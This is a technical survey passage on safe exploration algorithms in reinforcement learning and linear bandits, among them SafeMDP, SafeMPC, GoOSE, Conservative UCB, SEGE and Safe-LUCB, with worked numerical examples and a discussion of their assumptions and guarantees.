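Planning at level 0.98 took about six seconds per step, because the agent had to reason about safety and uncertain dynamics together. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) separated the two. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that transitions are known and deterministic. Only the safety value r(s) of each state is unknown, and it must be at least h for the state to be safe. For a rover, driving up a steep slope is therefore modelled as an unsafe move rather than one that may fail.

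SafeMDP models r with a Gaussian process and certifies states with SafeOpt's expansion rule. Its seed is a set of safe states among which the agent can travel without leaving the set. A single safe state is enough if it has an action that leads back to itself. In each round, the agent takes the set of states it may already visit and adds a new state s only if s passes three tests:

- **Safe:** SafeOpt's rule certifies s from the lower bound at some state in the set.
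- **Reachable:** a single action leads from some state in the set to s.
- **Returnable:** from s, the agent can get back to the set by passing only through states that pass the safety test.

A small grid with a dead end shows how the tests interact. It has five cells, with h = 0, L = 1 and exact readings. A, B and C lie in a row from left to right, with P below B and W below C. Distance is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between cells. The agent can move in both directions between A and B, B and C, C and W, and P and W. It can also drop from B into P, but it cannot climb back. The true safety values are 2 for A, 1.5 for B, 0.8 for C and P, and −0.1 for W, so only W is unsafe.

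The agent starts at A. The reading of 2 there certifies B, C and P as safe, but only B is one move away, so the agent goes to B and reads 1.5. It now knows this about the remaining cells:

| Cell | Lowest possible value | Safe | Reachable | Returnable | May enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| P | 0.5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| W | −0.5 | not certified | no | no | no |

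P fails the third test because its only exit leads to W. The agent goes to C and measures 0.8, which shows only that W's value is at least −0.2. It cannot certify W as safe, so exploration ends with A, B and C. Without the third test, the agent could have dropped into P, where it would have been safe but trapped.

If the value at C were 1.2, the agent could conclude that the value at W is at least 0.2. It could then enter P, because it would have a safe way back through W to C, although nothing about P itself would have changed.

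SafeMDP then takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain expander among the states it may visit. Its theorem has the same form as SafeOpt's, but the safety guarantee also covers every state the agent crosses between measurements. The rest of the theorem is about exploration, because the algorithm doesn't try to collect reward. The agent eventually finds every state it could certify as safe from its initial safe set with readings accurate to ε. Regret bounds for reinforcement learning with a known safe action in each state appeared from 2021 onward.

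Turchetta and colleagues also tested their method on data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre cells. The Mars Science Laboratory rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the limit at 25 degrees to leave a margin, which allows a climb of about 0.47 metres per cell. The rover started on fairly flat ground. There was a hill in one corner that it could not climb and a crater in another that it could not leave. Each algorithm ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move.

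SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return test soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. A version without the safety test treated the terrain as flat, drove across the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move. Random exploration also ended in an unsafe move. A version that sampled the most uncertain safe transition, without looking for expanders, stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

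These comparisons show that the rover needed both tests on this terrain. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because the researchers had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good exploration at this map resolution. They also fixed β at 2 and certified moves using only the intervals, not L. They say they chose this β for safety in each iteration, not over the whole run.

### Starting from a stabilising policy

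A list of safe cells is of little use for a machine that moves continuously and cannot stop at arbitrary points. But engineers usually have a controller that keeps such a machine steady near its normal operating point, and that controller can serve as the seed.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, describe the system as

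xₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ, uₜ) + g(xₜ, uₜ),

where x is the state, u is the control input, h is a known approximate model (no longer a safety threshold) and g is its unknown error. A state is safe under a policy if it lies in the policy's region of attraction. From anywhere in this region, the policy brings the system to its target without leaving the region. The learner starts with a policy π₀ that does this only for a small set of states, and tries to change the policy so that the region grows.

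To check a region, the learner uses a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step from every state with v(x) ≤ c lowers v, these states form a region of attraction, meaning that the system converges to the target from any of them. Because g is unknown, the learner requires v to fall even in the worst case consistent with its data.

Suppose the state is a single number x and v(x) = x². At x = 1 the model predicts a next state of 0.6, give or take 0.3. The next state is then at most 0.9, so v falls from 1 to at most 0.81. At x = 2 the prediction is 1.5, give or take 0.6. The next state could be 2.1, where v is 4.41. That is more than the current value of 4, so the learner cannot include x = 2 yet. If more data reduce the margin there to 0.3, the next state is at most 1.8 and v is at most 3.24, so the learner can include x = 2.

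The learner can check only finitely many states, so it lays a grid over the state space. At each grid point it requires v to fall by an extra amount, calculated from Lipschitz constants, to cover the states in between. It then chooses the policy with the largest certified region. Among the states and actions whose result is certain to stay inside that region, it tries the pair it is most uncertain about and updates its model. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the system never leaves the true region of attraction. The certified set also eventually covers everything that a learner with the same seed could certify if it knew the effect of each safe action on v to within ε.

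That theorem applies to an idealised algorithm that finds the best policy exactly, which is intractable. The practical version improves a neural network by gradient descent and then computes a certified region for the result, but it loses the guarantee of full exploration. In a simulated experiment, it had to balance a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The approximate model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 data points the certified region was clearly larger than at the start, the controller performed much better, and the pendulum had never fallen. Here too the researchers set β to 2, which gives a high probability for each state separately but not for all states at once. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the pendulum has only two.

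### Keeping a known safe region within reach

Berkenkamp and colleagues keep the system inside a region that the current policy can control. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, let it leave the known safe region as long as it has a plan for getting back. Their algorithm, SafeMPC, receives a backup controller and a region in which that controller keeps the system indefinitely. For a car, the backup might be a simple controller that holds it near the middle of its lane at low speed.

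At every step, SafeMPC plans T steps ahead. From the current state, it computes an ellipsoid that contains the next state with high probability, then another for the state after that, and so on. The plan is acceptable only if every ellipsoid lies within the safety constraints and the last one lies entirely within the known safe region. The system carries out only the first action before SafeMPC plans again. If SafeMPC finds no acceptable new plan, it follows the rest of the old one, which ends in the safe region, then hands over to the backup controller. Since the system starts in the safe region, it always has either a valid plan or the backup controller. Koller and colleagues use this argument to prove safety for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.

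The choice of T involves a trade-off. In the simulated pendulum, one-step plans let the system go only one step outside the safe region, so it soon stopped learning much. Longer plans let it go further, but the ellipsoids grew with each step, making the last one harder to fit into the safe region. Among plans of one to five steps, four gave the most information. With five, the learner was too cautious at first, when it knew little about the dynamics.

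In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) extended the method to a reinforcement learning task in which a cart balances a pole. They also relaxed the condition on the backup controller, allowing it to let the system leave the known region after entering it, as long as the system never violates the safety constraints. The learner must still be given both the region and the controller in advance.

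The 2019 paper also contrasts safety over the whole run with the per-step safety that many other control methods guarantee. A system with an independent 1% chance of failure at each step meets a 99% safety requirement at every step, but has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a failure.

### What each method must receive

The four approaches so far need different kinds of prior knowledge:

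| Method | Starting point | Dynamics | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | a home state | a prior belief over all transitions | links between transitions, as part of that belief |
| SafeMDP | safe states with safe paths between them | exact and deterministic | a kernel, a norm bound and a Lipschitz constant for the safety values |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | a policy that stabilises a small region | an approximate model | a Lyapunov function, Lipschitz constants, and a kernel and norm bound for the model's error |
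| SafeMPC | a backup controller and its safe region | an approximate model | Lipschitz constants, and a kernel and norm bound for the model's error |

A safe starting point can be easy or hard to find. A rover parked on flat ground, for example, is already in a safe state. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that engineers can design the starting policy π₀ from the approximate model, since most models are accurate near the operating point. In their experiment, a policy designed from a deliberately wrong model was good enough to start from.

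Koller and colleagues concede that a suitable controller and safe region are difficult to find for general systems. They too designed the controller for their pendulum from a wrong model, but they derived the safe region from the controller's true region of attraction, which they could know because the pendulum was simulated. An engineer with a real machine would have to establish that region some other way.

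### Checking only what another learner asks for

SafeMDP explores everything it can safely reach, even if the task needs only a small part of it. In 2019, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause introduced GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration) in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*. GoOSE is an add-on to a separate learner that does not account for safety. The learner proposes a decision, such as a state to visit. If GoOSE has already certified the decision as safe, the learner goes ahead. Otherwise, GoOSE takes safe measurements relevant to the decision until it can either certify it or rule it out. If GoOSE rules it out, the learner proposes another.

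GoOSE keeps a pessimistic and an optimistic set of decisions. Both also account for reachability and returnability. The separate learner may propose any decision in the optimistic set, but the agent may act only on decisions in the pessimistic set.

Suppose the agent in the five-cell grid has readings for A and B, and the separate learner proposes P. P could still be acceptable if W is safe, so GoOSE takes a reading at C. The reading of 0.8 shows that the agent can never certify W from C, so GoOSE removes P from the optimistic set. If the learner had proposed only A and B, GoOSE would never have gone to C.

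GoOSE needs the same kinds of input as SafeMDP: a safe seed, a Lipschitz constant, a norm bound and a graph of the possible moves. Its safety theorem holds for any rule GoOSE uses to rank measurements. In the worst case it may need as many measurements as full exploration, so how many it avoids depends on which points the separate learner selects.

In experiments on 800 artificial grid worlds, GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer samples than SafeMDP to find a first safe path to a given target. Another 64 tasks used maps of 16 places on Mars, with 10-metre cells. These tasks also tested SEO, a 2018 algorithm by Wachi, Sui and others that aims for a low-cost route but cannot guarantee finding one. The table gives the Mars results as percentages of SafeMDP's figures.

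| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Samples until the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

SafeMDP is a weak baseline here because it cannot take a target into account. The comparison with SEO is closer. GoOSE needed somewhat fewer samples and far less computation than SEO, but its exploration route had about 18 times the cost. Turchetta and colleagues note that GoOSE's ranking rule could also take route costs into account.

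GoOSE also works for the problems that SafeOpt addresses. On random functions of one or two variables, GoOSE combined with GP-UCB had lower average regret than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The advantage was greater with two variables, where the safe region has a longer boundary and the other algorithms take more samples on parts of the boundary that don't matter for finding the optimum.

### Random dynamics without a prior model, 2025

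By 2025, researchers no longer needed some of this prior knowledge. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) study systems that move continuously under random disturbances, such as a drone in gusty wind. Their learner needs no model of the dynamics, not even an approximate one, but it still needs a rule for steering the system that is known to be safe. They write that safe learning cannot begin without such a rule, which they call a safe control.

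For a control with parameters θ, let s(θ, t) be the probability that the system is in a safe state at time t. The learner has to know at least one pair (θ, t) for which s(θ, t) ≥ 1 − ε. This requirement is easy to meet if the system starts in a safe state, because every control is then safe at time zero, and the learner can try to extend the run from there.

The learner must also know a control and a time at which it can very probably reset the system to its starting conditions. This serves the same purpose as returnability in SafeMDP, since every run must end where the next can begin. The method also assumes that the distribution of states changes smoothly with the control and with time, and it needs upper bounds on the norms of the safety and reset functions. Overestimating these bounds keeps the learner safe but slows it down.

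The safety condition limits the probability of being in an unsafe state at each moment separately, not over a whole run. With ε = 0.1, at most 10% of runs are outside the safe region at any one time, but many more than 10% may leave it at some point if different runs leave at different times.

The guarantee can also require a lot of data. The learner repeats each control Q times to estimate the distribution of outcomes. For sufficiently smooth systems, the theorem bounds the number of controls, N, by a multiple of 1/η³, where η is the desired accuracy. A Q of the order of N³ is enough. Halving η therefore multiplies the bound on N by 8 and the corresponding Q by 512.

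Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the method on a simulated object moving in a square, with random disturbances that were strongest in one part of the square. Every run had to end near the centre. The learner started from one known control and chose 1,000 controls at each of several tolerances. With a strict tolerance, it covered much less of the control space. Controls close to the safety limit acted as bottlenecks, which can confine exploration to the connected group of safe controls around the starting control.

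The researchers then compared the predicted and true safety levels of 1,000 controls. The mean squared error was 0.70 with ε = 0.1, 0.37 with ε = 0.5 and 0.002 with no safety constraint. Since safety levels lie between 0 and 1, an error of 0.70 is very large. The method's estimates fall back towards zero far from its data, so the strict learner probably rated many safe controls as almost certainly unsafe.

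## Staying close to a baseline policy, 2016 to 2020

A company that wants to improve its website can restore the current page at any time, much as a learner can fall back on a safe backup controller. But the company usually has no fixed safety threshold. It knows only what share of its present income it is willing to risk, so the current page also determines what counts as an acceptable result. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) turns this situation into a bandit problem, using the example of a fictional company that can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point.

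The learner has a baseline arm with average reward μ₀ and K other arms with unknown average rewards between 0 and 1. If μ(a) is the average reward of arm a, the learner must satisfy

μ(a₁) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t for every t = 1, …, T,

where α is the share that the company is willing to lose. This is a cumulative constraint, but it must hold after every round, so good rounds have to come before the bad ones they pay for.

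### Saving up for exploration

The learner's reserve is the amount by which the left side of the constraint exceeds the right. Playing the baseline for one round adds αμ₀ to the reserve. Playing another arm a changes it by μ(a) − (1 − α)μ₀, which is negative if the arm is poor.

Suppose μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, so the learner must average at least 0.4 per round. There are three other arms, A, B and C, and for simplicity, one trial reveals an arm's exact value. A new arm could be worth nothing, so the learner needs a reserve of 0.4 before it can try one.

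| Round | Arm | Reward | Reserve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | baseline | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | baseline | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | baseline | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | baseline | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | A | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 | baseline | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 7 | B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 8 | C | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 9 | B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 | B | 0.7 | 1.0 |

After round 5 the reserve is too small to try another new arm, so the learner plays the baseline once more. B is better than the baseline and adds 0.3, which makes up for the poor result from C. After ten rounds the learner has earned 5.0, the same as the baseline would have, and has found a better arm.

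With noisy rewards, the learner can't compute its true reserve, so Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses a pessimistic estimate. It first picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as an ordinary bandit algorithm would. Then it estimates the reserve it would have after playing that arm, valuing every play of a non-baseline arm, including this one, at that arm's current lower confidence bound. It plays the arm if the result is at least zero and the baseline otherwise. More data on an arm usually raise its lower bound, which also raises the estimated value of all earlier plays of that arm.

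### What the constraint costs

The best arm has a mean reward of at least μ₀, so it always meets the constraint. The learner can therefore aim for the best arm overall, and the constraint only slows the learner down.

A simpler method, BudgetFirst, shows how much the timing matters. It plays the baseline until the reserve covers everything an ordinary bandit algorithm might lose over the whole run, and then switches to that algorithm for good. Its worst-case regret is of order √(KT)/(αμ₀), ignoring logarithms. For Conservative UCB, Wu and colleagues prove a bound of order

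√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows only logarithmically with T (it is not a Lipschitz constant here). The first term is the usual regret without a constraint. With α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, the factor 1/(αμ₀) is 20. BudgetFirst multiplies its whole regret by 20, whereas Conservative UCB has this factor only in the term that grows slowly.

They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Unless μ₀ is too close to 0 or 1, every algorithm that meets the constraint has, in some environment, an expected regret of at least about

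max{ K/(51.5 · αμ₀), √(KT)/7.2 }.

This lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. Its proof uses the constraint only at the last round, so the same worst-case bound applies to a company that checks its revenue once, at the end. In practice, checking throughout leads to higher regret because it prevents early exploration.

With four alternatives, 10,000 rounds and μ₀ = 0.5, the second term of the lower bound is about 28. The first term exceeds it only if α is below about 0.6%, so the lower bound does not rule out a mild constraint adding very little regret. Under a very strict constraint, with α = 1/T, playing the baseline for the entire run builds a total reserve of only μ₀, which is enough for a few bad rounds at most.

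The baseline's reward matters because the noise doesn't shrink when μ₀ does. Whatever μ₀ is, the learner needs (1 − α)/α baseline rounds to offset one round with zero reward, but with a poor baseline it has to cover the same uncertainty from a smaller reserve. The company also loses less while it waits if the baseline is nearly as good as the best arm.

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a baseline with a mean reward of 0.5, one arm with a mean of 0.6 and three with means of 0.4. With α = 0.1, its average regret eventually came close to that of an unconstrained algorithm. Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier method designed to meet the constraint only at the end, had low regret but broke the constraint in early rounds.

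### Learning from similar actions

A website with thousands of possible pages can't test each one separately, and the best page may depend on the visitor. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) describe each action by a vector φ of d features, which may change from round to round. The expected reward is ⟨θ, φ⟩, the sum of the features weighted by an unknown vector θ. Each observed reward is therefore evidence about θ, and so about the rewards of all the other actions.

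The baseline is now a policy, which may choose a different action in each round, and the learner must keep its total expected reward above 1 − α times the baseline's. The CLUCB algorithm picks the action that looks best under the most favourable θ in its confidence set. It plays this action only if the constraint would hold under the least favourable θ, and otherwise follows the baseline.

If r is the lowest expected reward the baseline earns in any round, and Δ and Δ′ are the smallest and largest gaps between the baseline and the best action, the regret is of order

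d√T · log T + C · Δ′ / (αr(αr + Δ)),

where C grows roughly with d² but does not depend on T. The learner plays the baseline only a limited number of times, however long the run. The proof compares two rates of growth. After m optimistic rounds, the learner's uncertainty about its total reward is of order √m, apart from logarithms, while the reserve those rounds have built grows in proportion to m. Beyond some m, the reserve always covers the uncertainty.

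In simulations with 100 actions, four features and the tenth-best action as the baseline, CLUCB never broke the constraint. The same algorithm without the safety check broke it in many of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small. CLUCB's average regret stayed flat while it followed the baseline, then fell towards that of the unconstrained algorithm.

### Why the first algorithms were too cautious

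In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues ran a version of Conservative UCB that was given its true reserve. Its regret was almost as low as an unconstrained algorithm's, while the ordinary version's was much higher. In that test, nearly all the extra regret came from underestimating the reserve rather than from the constraint itself.

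The new algorithm changes CLUCB in two ways. The first is how it calculates past reward. CLUCB uses its worst-case estimate of θ, even though it has already observed the rewards. The new algorithm adds up the observed rewards and subtracts a margin for noise. After m rounds this margin is of order √m, compared with √(dm) for CLUCB, where d is the number of features. With 100 features, the new margin is roughly ten times smaller.

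The second change gives the learner more than two options. Suppose its reserve allows any arm with a lower bound of at least 0.3, and the baseline is worth 0.5. Arm A could be worth anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and arm B anything from 0.35 to 0.8. The older algorithms select A for its high upper bound, reject it because its lower bound is below 0.3, and play the baseline. The new one plays B, which is allowed and may be better than the baseline.

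The changes don't improve the order of the regret bound, so the evidence for them is mainly experimental. The researchers generated 70 problems with ten arms each and reported the one where the new algorithm had the smallest advantage. On that problem, it cut regret by more than 51%. The new estimate of past rewards alone cut it by 43%, and the wider choice of arms alone by 12%. In the corresponding linear problem, with 100 features, the total reduction was 38%, and almost all of it came from the wider choice. On real ratings of jokes, the new algorithm had less than half CLUCB's regret.

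Garcelon and colleagues also considered a manager who checks the figures only at fixed intervals. The learner may fall below the required total between checks if playing the baseline until the next check would make up the shortfall. In the ten-round example, with a single check after round 10, the learner could try a new arm in round 1, because the shortfall would be at most 0.4 and nine baseline rounds would add 0.9.

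All these constraints concern expected rewards, and the learner meets them only with high probability. A firm in debt may care about the money it actually receives. The algorithm in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) meets the constraint on received rewards with certainty. As in the ten-round table, the learner tries another arm only if its total would still be high enough after a reward of zero. This works because rewards can't be negative and the baseline's reward is known and fixed. The expected extra regret doesn't grow with T. Du and colleagues note that researchers usually set the failure probability of the earlier algorithms to 1/T, which makes even CLUCB's extra term grow slowly with T.

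### A floor in every round

A clinic that needs every single treatment to be acceptable would use the stage-wise version of the constraint:

μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ for every t = 1, …, T.

In the ten-round example, this sets a floor of 0.4 in every round. Rounds 5 and 8 fall below it, and the reserve the learner has built cannot make up for the shortfall. If the arms are unrelated and could yield zero reward, the learner can never leave the baseline.

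Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, get around this by mixing actions. An action in their model is a vector, such as a combination of treatments, and its expected reward is linear in that vector. The learner knows a baseline action worth at least b₀ and must stay above a floor b < b₀. When it explores, it plays

(1 − ρ) · (safe action) + ρ · (random action),

with ρ small enough that even the worst random action can't pull the mixture below the floor.

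If the actions form a ball of radius R, no two of them are more than 2R apart. If θ has length at most S, moving an action by one unit changes its reward by at most S. Going a fraction ρ of the way from the safe action to any other therefore costs at most 2SRρ. The mixture is safe if this is no more than the slack b₀ − b, that is, if

ρ ≤ (b₀ − b) / (2SR).

In the simulation, R = S = 1, b₀ = 2.24 and the floor was 80% of b₀, so ρ could be at most 0.224. If the gap between b₀ and the floor were half as large, the learner could move only half as far.

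As their algorithm, SEGE, learns more about θ, it uses better safe actions in its mixes. It also estimates which action is best, and plays that action whenever the action's lower confidence bound is above the floor and SEGE has collected enough information. Its expected regret is of order √T · log T, which is close to the best possible rate for linear bandits even without a constraint. SEGE stayed above the floor in all 250 simulated runs. CLUCB, which only has to meet the cumulative constraint, fell below the floor early on, but its regret grew more slowly at first.

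If every round is above (1 − α)b₀, so is the average. SEGE can therefore also satisfy the cumulative constraint, provided that the failure probabilities of the individual rounds add up to an acceptable total.

### Perturbing the baseline

SEGE may explore in about √T rounds. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, reduce this to about log T. Their baseline policy may suggest a different action in each round. If the learner can't yet act on its own estimates, it plays the suggested action x with a small random perturbation:

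(1 − ρ)x + ρζ,

where ζ is a random vector of length 1. The perturbation is needed because playing the same baseline action repeatedly reveals θ in only one direction.

The largest allowed ρ follows from a short calculation. Let r be the expected reward of x. Since θ has length at most S, the random part can lower the reward by at most ρS, so the perturbed action is worth at least

(1 − ρ)r − ρS = r − ρ(r + S).

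The floor is (1 − α)r = r − αr. The action is therefore safe if ρ(r + S) ≤ αr, or

ρ ≤ αr / (r + S).

When r varies between rounds, Moradipari and colleagues put its lowest value in the numerator and its highest in the denominator, which gives a single ρ that is safe in every round.

In one of their simulations, the baseline's reward was 0.5, with α = 0.2 and S = 1, so ρ could be at most 1/15. The information from a perturbation grows with ρ², so in directions the baseline doesn't cover, 225 rounds at this ρ give about as much information as one round of playing ζ by itself. If the baseline's reward were only 0.05, ρ would have to be below 0.01, and the learner would need over 10,000 rounds to get the same information.

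The learner stops perturbing the baseline once it has enough information in every direction to be sure that the best action is in its certified set. The amount it needs grows only with log T, so the number of perturbed rounds does too. This number also depends heavily on α, because a smaller α reduces the information from each round and increases the amount required. If the baseline may be as good as the best action, halving α can multiply the bound on this number by about 16.

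Moradipari and colleagues give two algorithms. One is optimistic and has regret of order √T · log T. The other uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random θ near the current estimate and plays the certified action that would be best if that θ were the true one. This algorithm is easier to compute, but its regret is slightly higher, at √T · (log T)^1.5. In simulations with two-dimensional actions, the regret of both algorithms varied little between problems, while SEGE's varied a lot and grew faster at the start. These small synthetic problems don't show how the methods compare when there are many features.

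The floor applies only to a treatment's expected reward, so the paper goes too far in saying that its constraint keeps experimentation from harming any single patient.

### What the baseline must provide

All these guarantees are relative to the baseline, so they guarantee little if the baseline performs poorly. Khezeli and Bitar note that a learner could use any action as its baseline, because the bound on θ implies that an action of length ℓ is worth at least −Sℓ. For the baseline in their simulation, this gives a lower bound of about −2.25, although its true value is 2.24. A floor below −2.25 would be useless, since every action in the simulation is worth at least 0.4. Setting a useful floor requires evidence that the baseline performs well, which usually comes from having used it for a long time.

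The learner doesn't always need to know exactly how well the baseline performs. In the original problem without features, replacing a known μ₀ with an estimate only changes a constant in Wu and colleagues' regret bound from 6 to 7. In similar extensions for linear bandits by Kazerouni and colleagues and by Moradipari and colleagues, the learner assumes the baseline would have earned the highest plausible amount. For the stage-wise constraint, this multiplies the main term in the bound on the number of rounds that use the baseline by (2 − α)², which is less than 4. Both linear extensions still require the learner to know a positive lower bound on the baseline's reward.

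A floor on reward also doesn't protect against harms that the reward leaves out. If the reward is pain relief, a drug that relieves more pain than the baseline meets the floor even if it damages the liver. Moradipari and colleagues partly address this with a version in which the constraint has its own unknown parameter and feedback, but the floor is still a fraction of the baseline's value.

Lin and Moothedath (2026) make many of the same assumptions in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, but their learner faces M related tasks at once, such as recommending films to M users. The tasks have d features, but their unknown parameters depend on only k underlying factors, where k is much smaller than d. Learning each task separately with the 2020 method gives regret of order dM√T. Sharing data across tasks reduces this to order √(kMT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

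The learner begins with perturbed baseline actions, as in 2020. It must still know α and, for every task in every round, a baseline action and its reward. The analysis also assumes that the features of the chosen actions follow a normal distribution. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that this holds in the first phase, when the learner explores at random, but is restrictive later, when it chooses actions based on what it has learned.

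## Linear bandits with a known safe action, 2019 to 2024

From 2019 on, researchers studied linear bandits in which the learner knows a fixed limit in advance, such as a maximum 30% chance of side effects, and must stay within it in every round. A floor tied to a baseline's reward can't express this kind of limit. The best action often lies exactly at the limit, so the learner has to get close to the limit without crossing it.

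### Safe-LUCB's seed set

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis introduced the Safe-LUCB algorithm in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*. One of their examples is a power company that tries to cut costs by influencing its customers' demand but must always keep the grid within its operating limits.

An action is a vector x from a convex set that contains the zero vector in its interior. Its expected loss is μᵀx, where μ is an unknown vector, and the learner wants this loss to be as low as possible. The action is safe if

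μᵀBx ≤ c,

where the learner knows the matrix B and the threshold c > 0 but observes only the noisy loss.

The paper does not list a known safe action among its assumptions. Instead, it assumes that μ has length at most S, and the seed set follows from that. Before the first round, μ could be any vector v with ‖v‖ ≤ S, so the learner must require vᵀBx ≤ c for all of them. For a given x, the product vᵀBx is largest when v points in the same direction as Bx and has the full length S. Its value is then S‖Bx‖. An action is therefore safe for every possible μ exactly when

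S‖Bx‖ ≤ c, or equivalently ‖Bx‖ ≤ c/S.

The learner uses its prior knowledge to determine the seed set, which consists of the actions that satisfy this condition. The zero action is always safe, with a slack of c, and the learner uses this slack and the bound S to determine a region around zero that it can explore. With c = 0 and an invertible B, the seed set would contain only the zero action, and the learner could never try another.

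If S is smaller than the true length of μ, the seed set may contain unsafe actions, and the safety proof no longer applies. Doubling S as a precaution halves the size of the seed set in every direction. The zero action must also be a real option with no effect on the constraint, such as giving no drug.

### Exploring first, then optimising

Safe-LUCB has two phases. For the first T′ rounds, it plays random actions from the seed set. In every later round, it does the following:

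1. It estimates μ by regularised least squares and forms a confidence set around the estimate.
2. It certifies an action x if vᵀBx ≤ c for every v in the confidence set.
3. Among the certified actions, it plays the one with the lowest loss under the most favourable v in the confidence set.

The third step is the usual optimistic rule, which normally needs no separate exploration phase. In an ordinary bandit problem, the best action x\* is always available, so the learner chooses another action only if that action might be at least as good. In the safe problem, x\* may not be certified as safe yet. The learner can then keep choosing the best action it has certified and never collect the data it needs to certify x\*.

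Amani and colleagues show this in a simulation with two-dimensional actions. The best action, (−1, −1), is well within the safety limit but far outside the seed set, since its ‖Bx‖ is about 3.3 and the seed set allows at most about 1. The learner had certified this action as safe after 1,054 rounds of random exploration. A version without this initial exploration phase still hadn't certified it after 50,000 rounds.

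The necessary length of the first phase depends on the slack of the best action:

Δ = c − μᵀBx\*.

The paper's safety gap, Δ, measures how far the best action x\* is from the limit, not how far the known safe action is. If Δ is positive and the learner knows its value, an exploratory first phase of order log T/Δ² rounds is enough to keep x\* in the certified set for the rest of the run. Losses lie between −1 and 1, so each exploratory round adds at most 2 to the regret, and the total regret is of order √T · log T, as in a linear bandit without a constraint.

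If Δ is zero, the learner may never be able to certify x\* itself, but it can certify points on the line from zero to x\*. After T′ exploratory rounds, its uncertainty about the constraint is of order 1/√T′, so it can go all but a fraction of about 1/√T′ of the way. It loses about that much in each remaining round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is

T′ + T/√T′.

A longer first phase increases the first term and reduces the second. The two are equal at T′ = T^(2/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. This bound also holds when the learner doesn't know Δ. The paper leaves open whether a better rate is possible when Δ = 0.

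Amani and colleagues suggest a variant, GSLUCB, meant to avoid exploring longer than necessary when Δ is unknown. It computes a lower bound on Δ as it explores and stops exploring once that bound shows it has explored enough. They tested it on 20 random problems with 15 actions each, and its average regret came close to that of a learner that knew Δ. They give no separate regret theorem for this variant, and the lower bound is hard to compute unless the number of actions is finite.

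Safe-LUCB also works with a finite list of actions that changes each round. Each round's list must then include at least one action from the seed set, and the √T rate also requires that the best safe action always have positive slack. Later researchers adapted Safe-LUCB to Gaussian processes.

### Observing the cost directly

Moradipari and others proposed Safe-LTS in 2019 for a problem with more feedback, where the cost has its own unknown vector and the learner gets a noisy reading of the cost after every action. Safe-LTS applies Thompson sampling within the certified set. According to Pacchiano and colleagues, its regret is of order d^1.5 · √T/τ, where d is the number of dimensions and τ the threshold. The √T rate holds even if the best action has no slack. The known safe action is again the zero vector, and the proofs require the action set to contain all vectors of length up to τ/S,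 which form Safe-LUCB's seed set when B is the identity matrix. Later researchers also tried Thompson sampling without a known safe action.

The LC-LUCB algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues allows any known safe action x₀, not only the zero action. This action must be available in every round, but the other available actions may change. An action x has expected reward ⟨θ, x⟩ and expected cost ⟨μ, x⟩, both between 0 and 1, and the learner observes both with noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's actions must satisfy ⟨μ, x⟩ ≤ τ in all rounds. In the basic version, the learner knows the safe action's expected reward r₀ and expected cost c₀ < τ. The safety gap is τ − c₀.

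LC-LUCB has no separate exploration phase. Its uncertainty about an action x depends on

w(x) = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), with Σ = λI + the sum of xₛxₛᵀ over the earlier rounds s,

where λ > 0 is a small constant and I the identity matrix. The more often the learner has played actions in similar directions, the smaller w(x) is. The learner multiplies w(x) by

βₜ = R√(d · log((1 + (t − 1)L²/λ)/δ)) + √λ · S,

where R bounds the noise, L is the greatest length of an action and S bounds the lengths of θ and μ. With high probability, βₜ · w(x) is at least as large as the error in the estimated reward of x, for every action and round.

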